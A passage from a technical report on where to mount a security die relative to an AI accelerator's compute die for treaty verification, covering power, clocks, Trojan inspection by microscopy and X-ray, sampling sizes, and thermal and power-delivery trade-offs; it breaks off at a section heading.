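**Power.** If the compute die controlled the supply, it could switch the security die off or disturb it at a critical moment. A security die on an interposer can avoid this by drawing power through its own microbumps and interposer TSVs, but a separate supply is noisier. According to the roadmap, a small die with few capacitors can draw charge from a larger neighbour if they share a supply network. In its example, the small die's supply impedance on its own peaks above 1 ohm, compared with 0.1 ohm for the larger die. But sharing also lets electrical noise travel between the dies, and a compute die could be made to create such noise deliberately. A security die should therefore have its own capacitors, even though they take up area.

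A security die underneath can take its power directly from the package and pass the rest up to the compute die. *A survey on scheduling and mapping techniques in 3D Network-on-chip* (2022) describes a precedent, a power-delivery die densely packed with capacitors and TSVs that Graphcore bonded to its AI processor. A security die on top needs conductors through the compute die. Designers could reserve some that don't touch the compute die's circuits, but the compute die's designer draws them and could hide a switch in one, so the verifying state would have to check that part of the layout.

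Huffmire and colleagues think the processor and the security die should ideally have independent connections to the outside, though this may be expensive. Their second choice is for the processor to communicate through the security die, although a security die made on an older process may slow it down. Their last choice is for the security die to communicate through the processor. These three arrangements correspond roughly to using an interposer, putting the security die underneath and putting it on top. Huffmire and colleagues also suggest cheaper ways to give the security die its own connection, such as a serial cable, the standard port for testing chips, or taking turns with the processor on the same pins. A security die that sends a few kilobytes an hour could use any of these. If it signs its reports, a compute die in the path can block them but not alter them.

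**Clock and memory.** A security die that times its reports by the compute die's clock would record too few hours if that clock ran slow. A separate clock on the circuit board would be no safer, because the host controls the board. The security die could instead contain its own oscillator and regularly check the time with an outside party. A bonded die also needs the compute die's clock to sample its taps in step with that die, but it should use that clock for nothing else. The 30-megabyte log for a cluster of a million accelerators may not fit on a small die. Huffmire and colleagues suggest reserving part of the main memory and having the security die block the processor's access to it. An interposer die that isn't in the path to memory couldn't block that access, but it could encrypt the log and keep a short digest of the latest version. The host could then delete the log but not forge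 it or restore an old copy.

The host owns the power supply and can cut power to the security die wherever it is mounted, even if the die has a separate feed. A security die underneath the compute die could at least control the compute die's supply, so that cutting the security die's power would also stop the compute die.

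## Inspecting the security die before and after assembly

Being able to build and run the security die separately is of little use if the package contains a different one. Inspectors need to check that the die matches the published design, that it connects to the compute die as agreed, and that nothing else connects to it or provides a route around it.

Inspectors can largely check the security die itself before assembly, by taking loose dies from the production line and examining them destructively. This works equally well for both placements. To check the die's intended connections, they can run a known workload on the finished accelerator, because a missing tap or link would leave a gap in the die's record. Hidden connections are harder to find, since they can stay inactive during every test. Inspectors need an image to find one, and what is visible in an image of the finished package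 depends on whether the security die is mounted beside the compute die or bonded onto it.

### Comparing loose dies with the design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors can find hardware Trojans in real chips. A red team made ten changes to the design files of each of four chips, so that the chips no longer matched their files. Each change added or replaced logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. To find the changes, a blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, dissolved the rest and photographed the bottom layer, which contains the cells, with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared every cell with the type given in the design file.

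| Process | Logic cells | Area imaged (mm²) | Microscope time (hours) | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 34 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 23 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 53 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 36 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

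Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the photographs to learn whether poor images or the cells themselves had caused the earlier errors. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical conductors that appear as bright spots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells and cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. However, bright flecks in the 65-nanometre images produced more than 5,000 false alarms.

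Better analysis solves only part of the problem, because some cells with different functions look the same. In the 28-nanometre cell library, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns. Most of these pairs consisted of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues designed, but didn't manufacture, a Trojan that swaps just two such cells in a small open-source processor, which would then give every program full privileges.

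Anyone who controls the design can easily fix this. Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in those pairs from the 28-nanometre design, which increased its area by 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs there. The parties should adopt this rule for the security die. The three older libraries had far fewer look-alikes, which is another reason to use an older manufacturing process where link speeds allow it.

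This inspection would still miss two kinds of alteration. Photographs of the cell layer don't show the wiring above it, so inspectors would have to strip some dies layer by layer to check it. An attacker could also alter the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing any shapes. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that most imaging methods, including ordinary electron microscopy, would miss this. Dorschel and colleagues note that special microscopy can reveal doping, but expect it to be expensive across a whole die.

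At the speeds in the trial, photographing a security die of 10 square millimetres would take 5 to 21 days. At 28 nanometres, the newer method would raise about 950 false alarms per die. Inspectors could dismiss many of them by comparing several dies, because dust falls at random, while a change to the lithographic mask appears in the same place on every copy.

### X-ray tomography

Several methods can image a finished package without cutting it open. The table gives their typical performance. The acoustic figures and the first row's area and time are general estimates.

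| Method | Finest detail | Area or volume per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tomography of a package | 0.7 µm | About a millimetre across | Hours |
| Nanoscale X-ray tomography | 75–80 nm | 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours, perhaps under 2 |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ | 40 hours, perhaps 1 |
| Acoustic microscopy | Tens of µm | Whole package | Minutes |
| Infrared imaging | 1–2 µm | Whole small die | Seconds |

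Most of these methods require inspectors to remove the cooler, and they also conflict with tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a chip with its own built-in enclosure may need a larger one to keep tools away from its surface. If opening that larger enclosure disables the accelerator, inspectors must either take their images before the manufacturer seals it or accept losing the accelerator.

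X-ray tomography combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined an Nvidia P100, an accelerator mounted on a silicon interposer. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, they could make out the bumps but not the interposer's wiring directly beneath the microbumps. A hidden link between the compute die and its neighbour would probably run through that wiring.

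Yahyaei and colleagues advise that features be two to three times larger than the scan's resolution so that inspectors can interpret them reliably. Woychik and colleagues give 2 µm as the typical width of interposer wires, with 1 µm possible, so a scan with 0.7 µm resolution is at its limit. Resolution is worse for large packages because the X-ray source must be farther away to leave them room to rotate. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated production-line conditions and calculated a resolution of only about 7 µm.

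The same paper suggests making interposers easier to inspect with a 0.5 µm resolution scanner by placing bumps at least 25 µm apart and interposer wires at a pitch of at least 1.5 µm. Ordinary microbumps already meet the bump spacing rule. A management link has so few wires that designers could space them far apart, but an in-line die needs dense wiring. Inspectors could also scan sample interposers before any dies or microbumps cover them.

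A hybrid bond is much harder to examine. If the rule for bumps also held for bonding pads, a 6 µm pitch would require a resolution of about 0.12 µm. With copper covering a quarter of the surface, each pad would be about 3 µm wide, so a 0.7 µm scan might show whether the pads line up, but not whether they touch, because the gap at a failed joint may be only a few nanometres. Testing with a known workload is a better way to find a disconnected tap.

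Finer X-ray methods are slow and usually need a specially prepared sample. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that commercial tomography tools typically resolve between 300 nanometres and 1 µm. Their laboratory instrument reached 75 to 80 nanometres on a circuit made on a 130-nanometre process. Imaging a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over ten hours, though they believe two hours would have been enough. They had first thinned the silicon to 8.6 µm and the circuit layers to 3.3 µm. Even at two hours per region, imaging circuit layers of that thickness across a 10-square-millimetre die would take more than six years.

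Scans of flat samples also blur in depth, because the X-rays can't pass through the samples edge-on. In the instrument used by Fonseca and colleagues, detail should be 1.6 times coarser in depth than sideways. *LaminoDiff* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how similar blurring in circuit-board scans obscures which layer a feature belongs to and whether a via is continuous. In a face-to-face stack, inspectors could mistake a wire in one die for a wire in the other.

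### X-ray ptychography

Ptychography reconstructs an image of an object from the patterns that a narrow X-ray beam makes as it scatters. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that a group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland had reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough for modern transistors. The group used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce that to one hour.

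The group recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second, so 40 hours would cover only roughly 130 cubic micrometres. Even if imaging that volume took one hour, a security die of 10 square millimetres with 3.3 µm of circuit layers would need about 29 years of beam time. The same group writes in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. They hope to speed them up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips. For now, ptychography could help inspectors examine a suspicious spot but not search a whole die.

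The method is described as non-destructive, but in practice it can alter the chip. *BeST* (2026) reports an experiment on a commercial microcontroller in which the researchers worked on an exposed die and thinned it from the back. Radiation is also a concern. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), which examines packaged iPhone processors, classes even ordinary X-ray tomography as destructive because it exposes the chip to radiation. The host might therefore refuse to put a scanned accelerator back into service.

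Huang points out that few synchrotrons exist, so inspectors have to send a die to a distant laboratory, and somebody could swap or alter it on the way. The laboratory's results may therefore not describe the die that the inspectors sent.

### Acoustic microscopy

An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the package and records the echoes. Sound reflects strongly at a gap, so the image shows where two surfaces haven't joined. Woychik and colleagues call acoustic microscopy the main tool for finding voids at bonded interfaces, but add that noise, limited resolution and weak contrast degrade its images at fine pitch.

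The resolution of ultrasonic inspection depends largely on the wavelength. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so ultrasound at 200 megahertz has a wavelength of 42 µm, about seven times the pitch of bonds spaced 6 µm apart. Higher frequencies give finer detail but don't penetrate as far. Any cooler has to be removed before the inspection because the layers between it and the die produce echoes. Each additional die in a stack adds more echoes.

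Acoustic imaging can find voids, but it does not show the die's circuits, so it would not reveal a counterfeit security die that the host had bonded perfectly. A void might still be useful evidence, because a clumsy attempt to open the package could leave one. In a side-by-side package, the equivalent evidence would be a disturbed solder joint or a crack in the resin under the security die.

Recent work on hybrid-bonded parts concentrates on manufacturing faults. Woychik and colleagues describe neural networks that sharpen acoustic images by accounting for how sound waves travel, and others that combine acoustic, X-ray and electron-microscope data. They conclude that no single method captures all the faults reliably. Because real faults are rare, developers also train networks on synthetic examples. A treaty inspector should be cautious about these tools, because a network trained on dust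 and misalignment may not recognise a deliberate connection, especially if the host has disguised it as ordinary wiring.

### Infrared imaging through silicon

Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Huang uses this property to photograph a chip through its back after it is mounted on a circuit board. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layers and returns to a camera. Huang uses infrared lamps and modified consumer cameras, whereas a laboratory system that takes similar images costs roughly a million dollars.

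Each pixel in the sharpest of these photographs covers 1.13 µm, close to the limit for light of this wavelength. The photograph shows memory blocks and other large structures, but a logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 µm tall. Infrared imaging could therefore reveal a wrong layout or an extra memory block, but not a Trojan made by swapping two cells.

Huang proposes combining the photograph with a self-test. The chip would compute a checksum that depends on its internal state, so a counterfeit would need extra circuitry to produce the right answer. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough to make the extra circuitry visible on a 28-nanometre process. A security die with a published design could include such a test. According to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, makers of today's security chips do nothing to help users inspect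 them, so the parties would have to ask for such help from the start.

The position of the security die matters more for infrared imaging than for the other methods. Once the cooler is off, the camera has a clear view of the back of a security die that is mounted on an interposer or bonded on top of the compute die. In the bonded case, the security die's own metal layers would hide much of the bond below. If the security die is underneath the compute die, its back faces the interposer and the compute die covers its other side. The camera would then photograph the compute die, which the host is more likely to want to keep secret.

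### How many samples to destroy

Non-destructive methods leave enough gaps that inspectors would probably have to take some finished packages apart. Suppose the host has altered a share *a* of them. A package chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *a*, and *n* packages are all sound with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. To find at least one altered package with confidence *C*, inspectors need (1 − *a*)^*n* to be no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample:

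*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *a*)

For an altered share of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the result is 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Altered share | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula applies when inspectors choose samples at random from a large population and recognise every altered one. If they recognise only half, as the blue team did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the effective altered share is 0.5% and they need 598 samples.

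Destroying 299 loose security dies would be cheap, because a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds more than 6,000 dies of 10 square millimetres and the sample would use up about a twentieth of it. Inspectors could reduce the sample by choosing dies according to their position in the lithographic exposure, which can print about 80 dies of this size at once. If an attacker altered the mask at just one of those positions, random sampling would need 239 dies for 95% confidence of including an altered die. Taking one die from each position would need only 80 and would be certain to include an altered one.

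Destroying 299 finished accelerators would use up more than four racks of 72. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, they would cost about $12 million. That is 0.3% of a fleet of 100,000, and far less than duplicating the security processors might cost. Microscope time may be a tighter limit than money. At the speeds in the 2023 trial, one microscope would take between 4 and 17 years to photograph 299 security dies, whether the dies came from a wafer or from finished packages.

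Sampling works poorly against a host that needs to alter only a few accelerators. If the host altered 17 of 100,000 accelerators, enough for a run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to destroy about 16,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Infrared imaging could help because it can cover every package. If each package took ten minutes to handle, ten stations working around the clock could photograph the whole fleet in about ten weeks. Inspectors would find crude substitutions this way but miss subtle ones.

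Both placements need the same number of samples, but the work on each sample differs. Inspectors can mill into a security die from its exposed back if it sits on an interposer or on top of the compute die. If it sits underneath the compute die, they have to reach it from below, through the rest of the package, and the TSVs in its silicon would probably complicate the etching. Failed accelerators would be cheaper samples under either placement, but inspectors couldn't treat them as a random sample, because the host could decide which ones to report as failed.

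### Protecting the compute die's design

A host state could object that imaging a bonded pair would reveal the design of its compute die. This objection is weak for an accelerator on general sale, because a rival can buy one and take it apart, but much stronger for one the host designed for its own use.

With an interposer, the host can limit what inspectors learn, because they can examine the security die, its microbumps and the interposer without opening the compute die. In a face-to-face stack, the security die's connections lead directly to the top wiring of the compute die, so inspectors who follow them see that wiring. Taps require a deeper inspection. To confirm that a pad carries a matrix unit's start signal, inspectors have to trace the wire down to the transistors that produce it. Taps give bonding its wider coverage, but checking them requires the kind of inspection that a host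 is least likely to allow.

*ToSHI*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, explains that chip companies that combine dies from several suppliers don't receive the design files they would need to check them. Only the company that designed a die can validate it, and no independent body exists to do so. Publishing the security die's design removes this obstacle for that die but not for the compute die.

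Giving inspectors only part of the information could help protect the compute die. Puschner and colleagues released reduced design files with their photographs, and Dorschel and colleagues could still check the cells against them. Software could make the comparison and show inspectors only the cells that don't match. On the 28-nanometre chip, the newer method raised 91 false alarms among 1.47 million cells, so inspectors would have viewed about one cell in 16,000. Accelerators use much finer processes, though, and may produce far more false alarms.

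The parties could do this work in a joint laboratory, where staff from both sides prepare the samples together and the images stay on offline computers. Putting the laboratory near the assembly plant would also reduce the time samples spend in transit. Another approach, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for security logic inside an accelerator, is to confine the logic to dedicated blocks whose design the maker can publish. Designers could likewise group the taps in a few regions of the compute die and disclose only those regions.

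These measures protect secrets better than they establish trust. The 2023 trial assumed that the original design was trustworthy, and a match with the design file shows only that the factory followed it. If the host supplies the file for its own compute die, the file can accurately describe a circuit designed to deceive, and the die will still match. Inspecting only a disclosed region has a similar weakness, because the host could disguise a signal before it reaches that region. Limited views could satisfy the verifying state that it has the right security die, but to trust the taps, it would need people who understand the compute die's circuitry and are allowed to study it.

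## Heat and power delivery

An accelerator turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. The position of the security die determines which layers that heat must cross to escape and how the electricity gets in. Petrie and Aarne give a power figure of 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, which has two compute dies near the reticle limit. Over their combined area of about 1,640 square millimetres, that averages 0.7 watts per square millimetre (W/mm²), though the HBM uses some of the power. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap gives 1 to 3 W/mm² for high-performance packages in 2026 and projects 3 to 6 in 2028 and 20 to 30 in 2034. A placement that adds a few degrees today could become impractical within a few generations.

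The security die's own heat depends on its task. Mysore and colleagues estimate that the buffer and vertical connection for one tapped signal use 0.36 milliwatts on a 130-nanometre process. Even at that rate, the 1,536 taps in the counting design would use only about half a watt, so a bonded die that just counts events might need about a watt in total. An in-line die would use more because it has to receive and resend all the data. At an assumed 0.5 picojoules per bit on each link, handling the 5,656 GB/s that can leave a Rubin package would take about 23 watts, not counting encryption. On a 10-square-millimetre die, that is 2.3 W/mm², about three times the B200's average, though two security dies could share the load.

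### Three routes to the cooler

In a side-by-side package, the compute die lies face down, so heat from its transistors flows up through several hundred micrometres of silicon and a thin layer of paste or solder into the cold plate, without crossing the wiring layers. The security die sits under its own area of the cold plate, so heat from the two dies mostly takes separate paths.

If designers bond the security die face-to-face on the cooler side, the compute die has to lie face up. Heat from the compute die's transistors then crosses its wiring, the bond and the security die's wiring before it reaches the security die's silicon and the cooler. A face-to-back bond would be easier to cool, because the compute die could stay face down and heat would cross the wiring of only the security die.

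If the security die is on the substrate side, the compute die lies face down and its heat escapes as it would in a side-by-side package. The security die's heat, however, has to rise through the wiring of both dies and then through the rest of the compute die.

### What each layer adds

For heat that flows straight through a layer, the temperature difference between its two sides is

ΔT = *q* · *t* / *k*

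where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *t* is the layer's thickness and *k* is its thermal conductivity, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/m·K). At 1 W/mm², which is a million watts per square metre, 50 µm of silicon with a conductivity of 120 W/m·K adds 1,000,000 × 0.00005 / 120, or about 0.4 °C. Two micrometres of silicon dioxide, with a conductivity of 1.4 W/m·K, add about 1.4 °C even though the layer is 25 times thinner.

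In *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) measured the thermal conductivity of the layers in a real face-to-face stack with hybrid bonds at a pitch of about 2 µm. They polished more than ten samples down to different depths, heated small spots with a laser and tracked how the surface temperature changed. Conductivity averaged 127 W/m·K in the silicon and exceeded 9 in the bond layer, but was only 1 to 3 in the thin wiring layers. The last two rows of the table use their conductivities and the approximate layer thicknesses from their model.

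| Layer | Thickness (µm) | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Rise at 1 W/mm² (°C) | Rise at 5 W/mm² (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 50 | 120 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Silicon dioxide | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Wiring layers of one die | 5 | 1–3 | 1.7–5.0 | 8–25 |
| Hybrid bond | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Two sets of wiring and a bond would add roughly 4 to 10 °C at 1 W/mm² and 18 to 52 °C at a hot spot of 5 W/mm². The upper ends are probably too high, because the thickest wires conduct heat much better than the thin layers. Guo and colleagues measured 70 to 90 W/m·K in copper wires about 1 µm thick. The cooler still accounts for most of the temperature rise. At the thermal resistance the roadmap cites for a separate cold plate, the rise is 58 °C at 1 W/mm², and the extra layers would add about 6% to 18% to that. An operator could compensate with colder water or a slightly lower clock speed, but this would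 be much harder at the power densities expected in the 2030s.

The bond appears to be a minor obstacle to heat flow, though its conductivity is hard to predict. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, studied a face-to-back stack in which copper pads filled about 25% of one side of the bond and 4% of the other. From those shares, one would expect conductivities of about 100 and 20 W/m·K, but the measured values were 1.8 to 4.3 and 1.1 to 1.8. The two pad layers are so thin that together they would still add only about half a degree at 1 W/mm². *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process* (2026) describes heat flow between bonded insulators as still poorly understood, so it would be wise to measure the chosen bond's conductivity instead of calculating it from the amount of copper.

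Most of the thermal penalty of a face-to-face bond on the cooler side would remain even if the security die were small. Blank silicon could cover the rest of the compute die, but all the compute die's heat would still have to pass through the compute die's own wiring. Only heat from the area under the security die would also have to pass through the security die's wiring.

### Hot spots and sideways spreading

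The formula assumes that heat moves in only one direction. In thick silicon it also spreads sideways, which greatly reduces the temperature rise at small hot spots. If a round spot 100 µm across produced 5 W/mm² and the heat went straight up through 700 µm of silicon, it would add 29 °C. With sideways spreading, the rise at the centre of a small round source of radius *r* on a thick block is *q* · *r* / *k*, which gives about 2 °C for the same spot.

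Wiring layers are a few micrometres thick and conduct heat poorly, so heat crosses them before spreading far, and the simple calculation is nearly right for a spot of this size. A face-to-face bond on the side facing the cooler puts these layers between the hot spot and the thick silicon that would have spread its heat. The compute die's own silicon, now below the transistors, still spreads a little heat. But the manufacturer has to thin it to expose the TSVs, and Loh and Swaminathan warn that thinned dies trap heat in a smaller area.

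Guo and colleagues simulated a hot spot 10 µm wide that produced 10 W/mm². Replacing the silicon with silicon carbide lowered the peak temperature. Using diamond instead lowered it further, but the additional improvement was smaller because the wiring and bond layers still impeded heat flow. Making those layers more thermally conductive also lowered the peak. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) likewise identifies the bond, the thin silicon and the wiring as the main thermal bottlenecks in stacked logic.

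### Evidence from stacked chips

Mysore and colleagues simulated the closest equivalent to a bonded security die, a monitor that used 2.7 watts and covered 16 square millimetres. Placing it directly over the hottest part of a Pentium 4 raised the peak temperature from 54.8 to 55.9 °C. The peak was 55.8 °C with four monitors arranged to avoid the hot spot, and about 57.5 °C with eight monitors covering the whole processor.

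These results are encouraging, but they come from favorable conditions. The paper's percentages imply a processor of about 25 watts, and eight monitors were enough to cover it, so its average power density was only about 0.2 W/mm². The processor's power and outside connections also ran through the monitor layer, which implies that the monitor was on the substrate side. The 1.1 °C rise is therefore poor evidence for placing a die between a modern accelerator and its cooler.

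The simulation also shows a conflict between tapping the most useful signals and limiting heat. Mysore and colleagues chose the hot spot because the busiest parts of a processor usually yield the most information. On an accelerator, the matrix units are a main source of heat and also the parts a treaty monitor would most want to tap. Four monitors away from the hot spot were slightly better than one on top of it, but they would need longer wires to reach the signals. Valamehr and colleagues concede that a processor with a stacked security die will run hotter without extra cooling, and they propose paying for a better cooler.

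AMD put the memory die on top of the compute die in its first V-Cache processors and has since sold others with it underneath. AMD's *The Gaming Legend Continues* (2024) announced the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, a desktop processor with the 64-megabyte memory die moved underneath so that the cores are closer to the cooler. TechPowerUp's *AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D Review* explains that the memory die now also serves as a base, with TSVs around its edges that connect the cores to the substrate. According to the review, the cores should behave thermally like those of a processor with no stacked memory.

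TechInsights' *AMD Flips 3D V-Cache in New Ryzen 7 9800X3D Champion Gaming CPU* credits moving the cache die beneath the processor die with better cooling and higher clock rates, and reports AMD's claim of an 8% average gain in games over the previous generation. The processor cores were also new, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the move. Still, AMD chose to deliver power to the cores through another die to clear their path to the cooler. The earlier arrangement, with the cache on top, was also easier to cool than a face-to-face bond would be, because the processor die lay face down and its heat didn't have to cross its own wiring.

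Imec, a Belgian research institute, simulated a GPU with four stacks of twelve memory dies each, attached to its top with microbumps and cooled from above. The GPU reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory was beside it under the same cooling, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. Imec's engineers reduced the stacked version's temperature to 70.8 °C with changes that included removing the base die from each memory stack, merging memory dies, slowing the GPU and cooling the package from both sides.

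A single security die would raise the GPU's temperature far less than imec's memory stacks did. Each stack put at least a dozen dies in the path of the GPU's heat, all with their own wiring and joints, and microbumps conduct heat less well than a hybrid bond. The memory above the GPU also produced heat. If each stack had a base die as well, the 72.6 °C difference would average 5.6 °C per die. This average is crude, but it falls within the 4 to 10 °C estimated above for one die in a face-to-face bond. Keeping the heat path clear does help, but imec's headline figure is a poor guide to how much it would help in the case of one thin, low-power die.

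### Carrying 1,500 amperes

Power would be easier to deliver if the compute die were at the bottom of the stack, but that is the worst position for cooling. Loh and Swaminathan describe this as a basic tension in stacked designs, where improving power delivery tends to make cooling worse, and vice versa.

Power delivery is difficult because the current is large. At an assumed 0.8 volts, an accelerator that uses 1,200 watts draws 1,200 / 0.8 = 1,500 amperes, and the same current has to return to ground. Each through-silicon via (TSV) can carry only a limited current, because a large current in hot copper gradually moves the metal's atoms until the conductor fails. If the limit is 20 milliamperes for a TSV 10 µm wide, the package would need 75,000 TSVs for supply and 75,000 for return. If each occupies a square 20 µm wide, together they take up 60 square millimetres.

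| Placement of security die | Current through TSVs in the dies (A) | TSVs | Area (mm²) | Silicon that loses the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the compute die | None for the compute die | – | – | – |
| Cooler side, face-to-face | 1,500 | 150,000 | 60 | Compute dies |
| Substrate side, as large as the compute dies | 1,500 | 150,000 | 60 | Security dies |
| Substrate side, 10 mm² | 12.5 | 1,250 | 0.5 | Security die |

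A side-by-side package on a full silicon interposer also sends this current through TSVs, but those TSVs pass through silicon that has no transistors to displace. With a security die on the cooler side, the accelerator maker gives up nearly 4% of its most expensive silicon. The security die itself draws little current. If it uses one watt, it needs 1.25 amperes, or about 125 TSVs.

A small die on the substrate side cannot carry the compute die's whole supply, because the TSVs would need six times its area. Most of the current would have to go around it, through blank silicon with TSVs or through tall copper pillars. Only the part of the compute die directly above the security die would draw power through it. At 1 W/mm², that part needs 12.5 amperes, and the TSVs would occupy 5% of the security die. Under a 5 W/mm² hot spot, they would occupy 25%. Designers could put the security die under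 a cooler part of the compute die, but that would again move it further from the most useful taps.

The TSVs waste little power: if they are 50 µm long, the total voltage drop across supply and return is about 0.4 millivolts. The greater risk is in the wiring that spreads current sideways to circuits with no TSV nearby. To keep the total added drop to 1% of the supply voltage, the added path must have a total resistance below 5.3 millionths of an ohm, and even at that limit it would turn 12 watts into heat. Sudden changes in demand for current cause further drops. The roadmap projects that current will change by 1,000 amperes per microsecond in 2026 and more than ten times as fast by 2034. At the 2026 rate, each extra picohenry of inductance in the path adds another millivolt to the drop.

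One remedy is to bring power into the package at a higher voltage and convert it close to the transistors. At 48 volts, 1,200 watts requires only 25 amperes. The roadmap suggests putting the voltage regulators in the interposer, directly beneath the die or in a cavity in the substrate. But in a stack with the security die underneath the compute die, a regulator in the interposer would sit below both, so the full 1,500 amperes would still have to cross the security die's layer. A regulator inside the security die would solve that and give the security die direct control over the compute die's power supply. However, at an assumed 90% efficiency, it would produce 133 watts of heat under the compute die, and the parties would have to audit a much more complicated chip.

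### Power from the back of the chip

Intel and TSMC have developed processes that put a chip's power wiring on the back of the silicon, which frees the front for signals. The factory bonds the front of the wafer to a blank carrier, thins the silicon from the back until the transistors are within reach, and builds the power wiring on that side. The carrier stays on the finished die and faces the cooler.

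For a bonded security die, this changes the choice between the two sides. The compute die is already face up, so its heat crosses its own signal wiring wherever the security die is placed, and its power arrives from below without long TSVs. On the side opposite the substrate, a security die could replace part of the carrier and connect directly to the signals. The security die's wiring would add 1.7 to 5 °C at 1 W/mm², but only where it covers the compute die. On the substrate side, where the power wiring is, taps would have to come down through the transistor layer and between the power wires, and the security die would sit in the path of the supply current.

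Delivering power through the back of the compute die would therefore favour bonding the security die to the side facing the cooler, the opposite of what AMD chose for a conventional processor. It would also make hot spots worse, because it leaves so little silicon next to the transistors to spread their heat. A security die mounted beside the compute die would not worsen either problem.

### The security die's own temperature

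A security die beside the compute die can run cooler than the compute die if it has good contact with the cold plate, and that contact depends on its height. If the security die were 50 µm shorter than the compute die, and paste with a conductivity of 5 W/m·K filled the gap, the paste would add 10 °C for every W/mm² of heat the security die produced. A die that counts events would barely warm up, but an in-line die at 2.3 W/mm² would gain 23 °C.

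A security die bonded to the substrate side of the compute die can't be cooler than the part of the compute die above it, because its heat has to leave through the compute die. At 0.1 W/mm², it would run up to about 1 °C hotter. A security die bonded to the side facing the cooler would run a few degrees below the temperature of the transistors beneath it. In either position, the compute die's workload largely sets the security die's temperature.

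Chips age faster when hot. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of ageing is proportional to exp(−*E* / *k*B*T*), where *E* is the energy needed to start the damage, *k*B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a common value, heating a chip from 70 to 80 °C roughly doubles the rate.

The host could also use heat as an attack, overworking the compute die to destroy the security die. Huffmire and colleagues point out that an automatic shutdown would save the silicon but still interrupt the monitoring. For a treaty, that interruption is harmless if the compute die stops too. The security die should therefore tolerate temperatures higher than the compute die's shutdown temperature. The same rule makes sense on an interposer, because the host controls the coolant.

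The effect on timekeeping is easier to manage. If the frequency of the security die's oscillator drifted by 50 parts per million per degree, a 40 °C change would shift it by 0.2%, or about three minutes a day. Over a 100-day training run, the host could hide less than five hours. A temperature sensor could correct most of the error, and an outside party would detect the rest through regular time checks.

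Stored keys need more care because flash memory loses its charge faster at high temperatures. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead derives a key from tiny differences between individual pieces of hardware, so no permanent copy of the key exists. Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF into the tamper-resistant enclosure by measuring a conductive mesh in its wall, so that damage to the mesh would destroy the key. But copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per °C, so a 40 °C swing would change a copper mesh's reading by about 16%. The device would have to compare parts of the mesh that are at the same temperature, which is harder beside a chip with hot spots.

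Temperature sensors raise a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne list temperature and its rate of change among the signs of tampering an enclosure might watch for, but they also want false alarms to be rare. An accelerator can go from idle to 1,200 watts when a job starts. Under strict limits, the resulting temperature rise would trigger a false alarm that could destroy the accelerator.

### Fitting a tamper sensor under the cooler

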